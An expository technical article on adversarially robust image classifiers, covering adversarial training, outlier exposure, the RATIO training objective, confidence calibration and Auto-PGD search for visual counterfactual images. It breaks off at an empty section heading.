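# Perceptually aligned gradients and visual counterfactuals from classifiers robust on inliers and outliers

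## Adversarial examples, outliers and counterfactual images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog, truck or zebra. A visual counterfactual is a changed version of a picture that shows what would make the classifier choose a given class. For example, the dog in a photograph might acquire pointed ears, changing the classifier's answer from dog to cat. Searching for such a picture with an ordinary neural network usually fails, because the search finds a change that flips the answer but is invisible to people. If the network has been trained to withstand small worst-case changes, the same search tends to produce visible features of the new class. Researchers describe such a network as having perceptually aligned gradients.

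### Images, confidence and distance

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, here scaled to between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers. An image from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, has 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in pixel space, which has one dimension for each number, and changing the image moves the point.

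For an image $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The number $\hat p_k(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give confidences of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Calculus also gives the rate at which any chosen output, such as the confidence in "cat", changes with each number in the image. These rates form the input gradient. It has as many entries as the image, so one can display it as a picture. It points in the direction in which a small step raises the output fastest.

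How far a step moves an image depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a grey image has three pixels, all at 0.5. One change raises only the first pixel, to 0.8, and another raises all three to 0.6. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.3 in both cases. The l2 distance, or straight-line distance, is the square root of the summed squares, which is 0.3 for the first change and about 0.17 for the second. The l-infinity distance is the largest single change, which is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The l2 and l-infinity distances are therefore both smaller when the same total change is spread over more pixels. In a full-size image of 150,528 numbers, an l2 distance of 3, spread evenly, moves each number by about two of the 256 brightness levels that a screen can show. The largest distance that a change may cover is its perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$.

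### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible perturbation can make a network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation can fool a second network trained on different data. Such a perturbation creates an adversarial example by changing the classifier's answer without changing the image's true class.

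A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simple explanation of adversarial examples. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Raising every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$, and lowering every input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$, increases the score by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the score rises by 0.003 for three inputs, but by about 150 for the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture, even though each input changes by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method shifts every input by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, on a preprocessed version of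 CIFAR-10, one network misclassified 87% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97% in its wrong answers.

Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. For the same reason, training on it gives little protection against adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, whereas training on adversarial examples cut the rate from 89% to 18%.

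Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training (AT) the form in which most later work uses it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct class, and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the confidence in the correct class is low. The inner maximisation is an attack, a search for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and, if the image has left the permitted region, moves it back to the edge.

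Robustness is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks, a record at the time. Making a classifier robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without adversarial perturbations of l2 norm up to 0.314. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 9% to 69% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to 88%.

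### High confidence on outliers

All of this concerns inliers, images from the distribution the classifier was trained to label. An outlier, such as plain static or a house number shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles, belongs to none of the classes. Softmax has no output for "none of these", and ordinary networks do not make up for this by spreading their confidence evenly, with 10% for each of ten classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people cannot recognise as anything and that networks assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence.

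Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, are overconfident far from the training data because of their architecture. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. Moving outward from the origin in almost any direction eventually leads into a piece that extends forever, where the gaps between the logits keep growing and the confidence in one class tends to 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose values are limited to the range from 0 to 1, so the paper's measurements matter more. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average top confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. When Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point of highest confidence,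 the average rose to 1.00, and the resulting images had no structure resembling any of the ten classes.

The AT objective contains only training images and their neighbourhoods. It puts no limit on confidence anywhere else.

### Counterfactual explanations

The idea of explaining a decision by a counterfactual came into machine learning largely through a law journal article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Their example is a refused loan: the bank turned you down because your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have had the loan. Such a statement describes how the decision depends on outside facts and leaves the inner workings of the algorithm alone. An ideal one names the smallest change that suffices, the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs. To compute it, one holds the trained model $f$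 fixed and looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures the distance from the original input $x$, and $\lambda$ grows until the output is close enough to $y'$. For tables of personal data Wachter and colleagues recommended a weighted l1 distance, because it tends to alter a few variables and leave the rest untouched, which makes for an explanation that people can follow.

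They also recognised that images pose a difficulty, because the smallest change that alters an image's classification is what adversarial attacks compute. They described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name", but distinguished the two on two grounds. Attackers use distances that favour tiny changes to many variables, and the resulting images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not come from a possible world. They warned that more research would be necessary before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers.

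Researchers still disagree about whether realism or distance distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples. According to *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), Browne and Swift argued in 2020 that neither does, and that only the meaning of the changed features does. Zaher and colleagues agree that realism is not the test, because some adversarial examples are realistic images too, but they maintain that distance can be if it is measured in the features of a robust network.

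For images, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, fix the budget in advance and ask for the highest confidence within it. The visual counterfactual of $x$ for a target class $t$ is

$$x^{(t)} = \underset{z \in [0,1]^d,\; \|x-z\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \hat p_t(z)$$

A targeted attack uses the same procedure. On an ordinary network, it reaches very high confidence almost at once, and the only visible change is fine-grained noise. On a robust network with a large enough perturbation budget, it adds features of class $t$. The result is then no longer an adversarial example, because a person would agree that the class has changed or at least become doubtful.

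A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues shows how one procedure can have such different results. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each mostly random but with a mean of 0.04 times the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an adversary who may shift every feature by 0.08 can reverse the sign of all their means, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. AT against that adversary yields a classifier that uses only the strong feature. It is right only 95% of the time, but no shift smaller than 1 can change its prediction.

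A counterfactual search on the first classifier can succeed with a barely noticeable shift in thousands of weak features, while on the second it succeeds only with a large change to the strong feature. If the strong features in photographs are things such as stripes and ears, the search has to produce stripes and ears. The toy problem does not show that strong features are of this kind, and there are several competing explanations for why they so often are.

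Adversarial perturbations for ordinary networks may also not be entirely noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the perturbations from several networks, after which frog-shaped features appeared. The perturbations can therefore contain some recognisable structure, but it is too faint and too mixed with other patterns to explain anything in a single image.

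### The discovery of aligned gradients

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also brought perceptually aligned gradients to wide notice. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss for individual images, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients looked like static for ordinary networks but followed edges and other perceptually relevant parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training, 4.7 against 0.314 on CIFAR-10 and 40 against 1 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that groups many animal classes into a few broad ones. Although the attack only pushed each image away from its correct class, without a target class, the results on robust networks often looked like members of another class. The evidence consisted of pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues described their gradient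 experiments as "only exploratory". They also credited Ross and Doshi-Velez, who had penalised large input gradients during training in 2018 and seen similar effects on digits and characters.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the observation to create and edit images by pushing them towards a chosen class. Their ImageNet classifier had a standard design, an l2 training budget of 3 and an accuracy of only 45%. To generate a picture of a class, they sampled a blurry starting image with roughly the colours and layout of that class, then took 60 gradient steps within a distance of 40. With small variations, the same procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution images and turned sketches into something like photographs.

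Santurkar and colleagues' method did better than BigGAN, then the leading image generator, on one standard score and much worse on another. Its Inception Score, which is high when a separate network classifies the images confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of produced images is from real ones and is better when lower, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues give the likely reason, which is that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which carry over to other networks and inflate a score based on confidence. FID is the better guide here, and by that measure the images are well short of realistic.

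Following a classifier's gradient changes an image using the features the classifier has learned for the target class, including any that aren't part of the object itself. One classifier, trained with an l-infinity budget to separate horses from zebras, had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, so using it to turn zebras into horses failed.

Both papers used AT, which left open whether the effect came from robustness or from AT itself. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named the phenomenon and tested it on randomized smoothing. This method averages a network's outputs over many copies of an image with random noise added, and its prediction provably stays constant within a certain l2 distance. They compared an ordinary, an adversarially trained and a smoothed ImageNet network at the same perturbation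 budget of 40. Features of the target class appeared with both robust networks but not with the ordinary one. Smoothing with a lot of noise tended to produce one coherent object, while using little noise tended to scatter parts of the object across the image. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence. For example, a synthesised solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes.

This evidence again comes from inspecting images, though the images and targets were chosen at random. Aligned gradients are therefore unlikely to be specific to AT. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, later tested the converse by training networks directly for aligned gradients, and found that the networks became markedly more robust.

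### One gradient or many steps

The term "perceptually aligned gradients" has come to cover two observations. The first is that a single gradient, computed at one image, highlights the object already there. The second, which is how Kaur and colleagues define the term, is that many gradient steps in succession draw an object that was not there before. Counterfactual images need the second property, and evidence for the first is not enough to establish it. A gradient that traces the outline of a dog shows where the classifier is sensitive, but it need not contain any hint of a cat. A sequence of steps also depends on the gradients at every image along the way, most of which are much further from the starting image than any image used in training.

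AT controls the classifier's behaviour close to inliers, but a long search can leave that region or start from an outlier. Augustin and colleagues therefore combined AT with a term that enforces low confidence near outliers, a method they named RATIO. On CIFAR-10 photographs, its counterfactuals looked much like those from AT alone. When the search started from outliers, however, the AT network became highly confident before strong features of the class were visible. It is still unclear whether robustness on outliers changes the images, the classifier's confidence in them, or both.

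## Training a classifier to be robust on inliers and outliers

RATIO trains a single network to assign high confidence to the correct class on inliers and the same low confidence to every class on outliers. Both requirements apply to the worst image an attack can find within a set distance of each training image.

### From cross-entropy to the RATIO objective

The cross-entropy loss serves for both requirements. It compares a target distribution $p$ over the $K$ classes with the network's output $\hat p$:

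$$L(p, \hat p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln \hat p_j$$

(The published RATIO paper omits the minus sign, evidently a slip, since minimising the printed expression would push confidence in the correct class towards zero.)

For an inlier of class $y$, the target $e_y$ puts all the probability on $y$, and the loss reduces to $-\ln \hat p_y$, which is 0.11 at a confidence of 0.9 and 2.30 at a confidence of 0.1. For an outlier, the target is the uniform distribution $\mathbf{1}/K$, and the loss is the average of $-\ln \hat p_j$ over all classes. With ten classes, a uniform output gives the lowest possible loss, ln 10 = 2.30. An output with 0.9 on one class and the rest spread evenly gives a loss of about 4.06, because the other nine classes each have a confidence of 0.011, and $-\ln 0.011$ is 4.5. Raising the 0.9 to 0.99 increases the loss to about 6.12.

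*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) added this outlier loss, with a weight of 0.5, to the ordinary training loss of image classifiers. Images that the network classifies with low confidence are then flagged as outliers. On CIFAR-10, with the confidence threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 34.9% of inliers, and outlier exposure reduced this to 9.5%. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, so what the network learned generalized beyond the outliers it was trained on.

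Outlier exposure constrains a network only at the outliers used in training, so its confidence can still be high on nearby images. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for low confidence on smoothed noise. Its average top confidence on fresh noise was 0.10, the minimum for ten classes, but rose to 0.985 when they searched for high-confidence images within an l-infinity distance of 0.3 of each noise image. Their method, ACET, runs this search during training and applies the loss to the highest-confidence image found, which reduced the average after the search to 0.11.

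Hein and colleagues used the logarithm of the highest confidence as the outlier loss. Augustin and colleagues found this harder to optimise and replaced it with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Both losses are lowest for a uniform output, so they kept the name ACET for their version, which also measures distance in l2:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[L(e_y, \hat p(x))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K, \hat p(z))\Big]$$

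RATIO adds the AT maximisation to the inlier term:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} L(e_y, \hat p(z))\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K, \hat p(z))\Big]$$

The attack on an inlier searches for a nearby image on which the network is less confident in the correct class, while the attack on an outlier searches for one on which it is more confident in any class. The older methods are special cases, with $\lambda = 0$ giving AT, $\epsilon_i = 0$ giving ACET, and both radii set to zero giving outlier exposure. The weight $\lambda$ represents the number of outliers per inlier that the network will receive in use.

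### The training recipe

Augustin and colleagues trained RATIO networks on CIFAR-10 and, at full resolution, on Restricted ImageNet. The main settings were as follows.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier radius $\epsilon_i$ | 0.25 or 0.5 | 1.75 or 3.5 |
| Attack on inliers | 7 steps of size 0.1 | 7 steps of size 0.7 |
| Outlier radius $\epsilon_o$ | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Attack on outliers | 20 to 40 steps of size 0.1 | 10 steps of size 1.0 |
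| Batch | 128 perturbed inliers, 128 perturbed outliers | the same, plus 128 unaltered inliers |
| Source of outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | the other ImageNet classes |

A number after a method's name gives its inlier radius, so RATIO-0.25 is the CIFAR-10 network with $\epsilon_i = 0.25$.

The inlier radius must be small enough that no change within it alters an image's true class, and a larger radius lowers accuracy. An l2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 2.3 of 256 brightness levels. Outliers allow a larger radius, since a photograph of a chair needs more than a slight change before a confident answer of "dog" is justified. But even for outliers, Augustin and colleagues doubted whether anyone should enforce robustness beyond a distance of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, where they saw recognisable features of a new class appear.

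The radii for Restricted ImageNet are all seven times as large, which keeps the average change per pixel value the same. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 image, and the l2 distance of an evenly spread change grows with the square root of that count.

The attack has to find a nearly worst image in few steps, because each step requires another gradient computation. On inliers, Augustin and colleagues did not have the attack maximise the cross-entropy directly. Instead, it maximised the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one:

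$$\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} \; \max_{j \ne y} f_j(z) - f_y(z)$$

With only seven steps, the substitute formula gave images with a higher cross-entropy than searching for high cross-entropy directly. Training still updates the weights using the gradient of the cross-entropy, so the substitution affects only which images the network trains on. For outliers, which have no correct class to put in the formula, the attack maximises the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution.

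Seven steps of 0.1 add up to 0.7 (ignoring the attack's momentum), which is enough to reach the edge of an inlier region of radius 0.5 but not of an outlier region of radius 1.0. The outlier attack therefore starts with 20 steps and grows to 40 during training. Each attack step takes one gradient computation, and so does the weight update. An inlier therefore needs 8 gradient computations and an outlier 21 to 41, so a RATIO batch needs roughly four to six times as many as an AT batch. On Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues cut the outlier attack to ten steps to save computation. They also added a loss on unaltered inliers after ordinary accuracy dropped unexpectedly on that dataset.

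AT tends to overfit, so its robustness on new images peaks before training ends and then declines. Augustin and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring robust accuracy on the test images under the weak seven-step attack. Using the test set this way inflates the final figures a little, probably more for AT than for RATIO, because RATIO's robustness was highest at the end of training.

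### How training fails

ACET is hard to train by itself. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet50, a 50-layer network, training repeatedly ended with an average top confidence of about 0.1 on inliers, because the network gave all ten classes nearly equal probability on every input. Augustin and colleagues obtained a working ACET network only with the smaller ResNet18 and a shorter schedule, and even that did not work on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. RATIO uses the same outlier loss but trained without trouble on both datasets. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the AT term stabilises training, but do not explain how.

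A weak attack causes a failure that is harder to notice. If the attack misses the high-confidence images near an outlier, the training loss is low even as the network becomes less robust. Augustin and colleagues saw this in ACET training with 20 attack steps, so they increased the number. A low training loss on outliers is therefore evidence of success only if a stronger, separate attack also fails to find high-confidence images.

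Even the separate test can mislead, because ACET trains a network to be flat around outliers, and where the output is constant, the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) therefore started the attack from several points, including a version of the image with reduced contrast, and added an attack that uses no gradients. They measured the result by AUC, here the chance that a random inlier receives higher confidence than a random outlier. An ACET network that they had retrained on CIFAR-10 scored 99.3% with unaltered house numbers as outliers, but 4.6% once the attack had changed each pixel value in those images by up to 0.01. Augustin and colleagues had measured 82% for their own ACET network, averaged over several kinds of outliers and under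 a different attack. Meinke and colleagues report that the same training procedure sometimes yields almost no robustness, so a good result from one run may not be repeated in the next. Their main comparison did not include RATIO, so it does not show how well RATIO would withstand their attacks.

Their alternative, ProoD, limits confidence without having to find the worst image. A separate small network estimates the probability that an image is an inlier, and a layer-by-layer calculation gives an upper limit on that probability across the whole neighbourhood of an outlier. If the limit is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 anywhere in the neighbourhood. The guarantees cover only small l-infinity changes. ProoD also does not make the classifier robust on inliers, so it cannot replace the AT term that counterfactual images depend on.

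### Choosing the outliers

The objective does not specify which images should represent "everything else". Noise is easy to produce, but a network learns little about photographs from it. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, ACET with noise outliers lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average top confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but left it at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using inliers with added noise as outliers, but the network memorised the noise pattern.

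They concluded that a good outlier set is large, realistic and varied. Variety mattered more than size. When they used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, going from 10 classes to 30 clearly improved detection, but adding more classes had almost no further effect. With 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures gathered from the web, 50,000 images worked nearly as well as far more.

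Training outliers must not differ from inliers in a trivial way. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) warn in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that shrinking the two sets with different resizing methods is enough to spoil training. The network learns to recognise the traces of resizing, so its outlier loss falls almost to zero, but it does no better on new outliers.

The opposite mistake is to let inliers into the outlier set. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images, but other photographs of dogs and trucks remain, and each trains the network to be unsure about dogs and trucks. Restricted ImageNet has a milder form of this problem because its classes include insects, and Meinke and colleagues point out that pictures of flowers are hard to separate from pictures of insects sitting on flowers.

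Augustin and colleagues used Tiny Images for CIFAR-10, but the collection's creators withdrew it the year the paper appeared. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, had found slurs among its labels and offensive pictures among its images. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020) in *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs*, the creators said the images were too many and too small to be sure of removing all offensive content by hand. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

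Two replacements are in use. One is a subset of 300,000 images that Hendrycks and colleagues offer in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed pictures of CIFAR classes and images with divisive metadata, but the subset is still part of the collection whose creators asked for its deletion. According to the documentation of pytorch-ood, a software library for outlier detection, this subset is often used to train more robust models.

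Meinke and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used OpenImages, a separate collection of photographs. It helps less with outliers that resemble the inliers. With Tiny Images, outlier exposure raised the AUC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 from 87.8% to 94.8%. With OpenImages it rose only from 89.6% to 90.0%, although the gains on less similar outliers were large. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments also augmented the training images differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of Tiny Images to the fact that the makers of CIFAR drew their images from it, so the outliers match the inliers in everything but content. Restricted ImageNet has the same advantage, because its outliers are the leftover ImageNet classes, but ImageNet raises ethical problems too. Prabhu and Birhane called for pornographic pictures and pictures taken without consent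 to be removed from the same edition of ImageNet.

### Accuracy

Augustin and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is much stronger than the one used in training. The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at l2 distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 |
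| AT-0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 |
| AT-0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |

RATIO-0.25 is as robust as AT-0.5 at this distance and 2.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. At the larger distance of 1.0, RATIO-0.25 is less robust, with 34% robust accuracy compared with 38% for AT-0.5.

Comparing networks with the same inlier radius isolates the effect of the outlier term. At radius 0.25, the term raises robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by half a point. At radius 0.5, it improves both slightly. On CIFAR-100, it again raises robust accuracy, by 2 to 5 points, but lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.4 points at both radii. The outlier term therefore mainly improves robustness, and the gain in ordinary accuracy comes from being able to train with a smaller inlier radius.

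Augustin and colleagues offer two reasons for the surprising benefit of training on unrelated images. First, training on perturbed outliers teaches the network not to change its confidence in response to spurious features, and this carries over to inliers. The ACET result supports the first reason, since that network was never trained on perturbed inliers and still reached 52.3% robust accuracy. Second, RATIO trains on more images. Both terms of its loss encourage a constant output around each image, so the outliers act as additional training data and reduce overfitting.

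The experiments do not separate these explanations. That would require an AT network that received the same number of extra images in some other form. The results on house numbers do show that the choice of outliers matters. With Tiny Images as outliers, robust accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.8 points, probably because photographs are so easy to tell from digits that the network learns little from robust training on them.

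### Rescaling confidence by temperature

A RATIO network is too unsure of itself on inliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the reason for the simpler case of outlier exposure. If $p(\text{in}\,|\,x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ comes from the inliers in the training mixture, the output that minimises the expected loss is

$$\hat p(y\,|\,x) = p(\text{in}\,|\,x)\, p(y\,|\,x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in}\,|\,x)}{K}$$

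Suppose a blurry photograph is equally likely to be an inlier or an outlier, and certainly shows a dog if it is an inlier. With ten classes, the best confidence in "dog" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. This is sensible if half of all images are outliers, as in training, but too low for a test set containing only inliers.

People compare networks' counterfactual images by how confident each network is when a new feature appears, but a confidence of 0.6 from RATIO may correspond to the same certainty as 0.9 from AT. Augustin and colleagues therefore put the networks on a common scale by dividing all logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 raises the top confidence, and one above 1 lowers it. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.43 raises the top confidence from 0.67 to 0.90. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays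 the same.

They chose the temperature that minimised the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts images into groups by top confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A network that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other level, has an error of zero. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, the results were:

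| Training | Error before (%) | Temperature | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 1.61 | 0.7 |
| AT-0.5 | 2.0 | 1.11 | 1.0 |
| ACET | 31.5 | 0.35 | 6.7 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 25.0 | 0.41 | 5.7 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 26.1 | 0.43 | 4.6 |

The networks trained on outliers needed temperatures well below 1, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts little underconfidence when inliers and outliers are easy to tell apart, and for RATIO-0.25 on house numbers the error before rescaling was only 1.2%.

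On the regular CIFAR-10 test set, rescaling reduced the error of RATIO-0.25 from 20.0% to 2.7%. The error of AT-0.5 rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, presumably because its temperature had been fitted to the slightly different images of CIFAR-10.1. After rescaling, the two networks' errors are close enough for their confidences to be compared.

Rescaling also makes the classifier's predictions on outliers more confident, which partly undoes the low confidence it learned in training. This effect is limited because a uniform output has equal logits and stays uniform at any temperature. Whether to rescale depends on the inputs the classifier will receive. On a test mixture of half inliers and half outliers, with random labels for the outliers, the calibration error without rescaling was 6.6% for RATIO-0.25 and 24.2% for AT-0.5.

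## Producing a counterfactual image from the classifier's gradient

After training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The search starts from a photograph $x$ and, as defined earlier, looks for the valid image within the budget $\epsilon$ that has the highest confidence in a target class $t$. In practice it maximises the logarithm of that confidence, $\log \hat p_t(z)$. The budget can limit any distance of the following form between $x$ and a candidate image $z$ with $d$ values:

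$$\|z-x\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |z_i-x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the l1 or l2 distance, and values in between also define distances. The search needs only the classifier's gradient, so it works the same way for AT and RATIO networks.

The logarithm does not affect which image is best, because it rises whenever the confidence rises, but it gives a more useful gradient:

$$\nabla \log \hat p_t = \nabla f_t - \sum_{j=1}^K \hat p_j \nabla f_j$$

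A step in this direction raises the target's logit relative to the others, weighting each rival class by its current confidence. If the confidence in "cat" is 0.0001, the gradient of the confidence is ten thousand times smaller than the gradient of its logarithm. Near full confidence the terms cancel, and rounding can make the gradient exactly zero, which ends the search even if budget remains. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, describe a non-robust network whose counterfactuals reached maximum confidence well inside the permitted region and therefore barely differed from the originals.

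Wachter and colleagues included distance in the objective, weighted by $\lambda$. Boreiko and colleagues preferred a fixed budget $\epsilon$ because it is a distance that one can choose and report, whereas $\lambda$ has no direct interpretation. The drawback is that the result is no longer the smallest change that alters the decision, because the search continues within the budget after the decision has changed, for as long as the confidence can rise.

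### The projected gradient procedure

Augustin and colleagues solved the problem with 500 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had developed it to test how robust networks are. With an l2 budget it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from the original plus random noise that stays within the budget.
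2. Compute the gradient of the log-confidence at the current image, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Move the image along the gradient by the current step size. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of the permitted region.
4. If the image is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, scale the whole change down to length $\epsilon$. With a budget of 3 and a change of length 4, this multiplies the change in every value by 0.75. Then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This only moves values back towards the original, so the image stays within the budget.
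5. Add momentum by taking 75% of the move just computed and 25% of the previous one, and project again.
6. If the new image has a higher target confidence than any before it, store it as the best so far.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for a set number of iterations. The output is the stored image, which may not be the last one produced.

The algorithm starts with large steps to explore the region and reduces them to refine a good candidate. It considers halving the step size at checkpoints 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99% of the way through the iterations. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and the step size was not reduced at that checkpoint. After halving, the search returns to the best image found so far. In a 500-step search with a budget of 3, the step size can fall from 6 to about 0.02.

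Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so stopping a 500-step search after 75 steps does not give the same result as a 75-step search. Croce and Hein found that with more iterations the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. They also compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step variants on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Those tests used small perturbation budgets and counted any wrong answer as a success, so they are only indirect evidence for using Auto-PGD to generate counterfactuals. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses Auto-PGD, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which contains two versions of it.

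The objective has many local peaks, and finding the highest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm efficiently finds the best image in every case. Boreiko and colleagues therefore ran the search five times from random starting points, with 75 steps each, and kept the image with the highest log-confidence. That takes 375 gradient computations, compared with 500 for the single long search. The confidence they report is a lower limit on the highest confidence the budget allows, and a feature may be missing because of the search rather than the classifier.

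Neither procedure checks whether the image looks real. Any realism in the result comes from the classifier's gradients and from the limit on distance.

### Target class and budget

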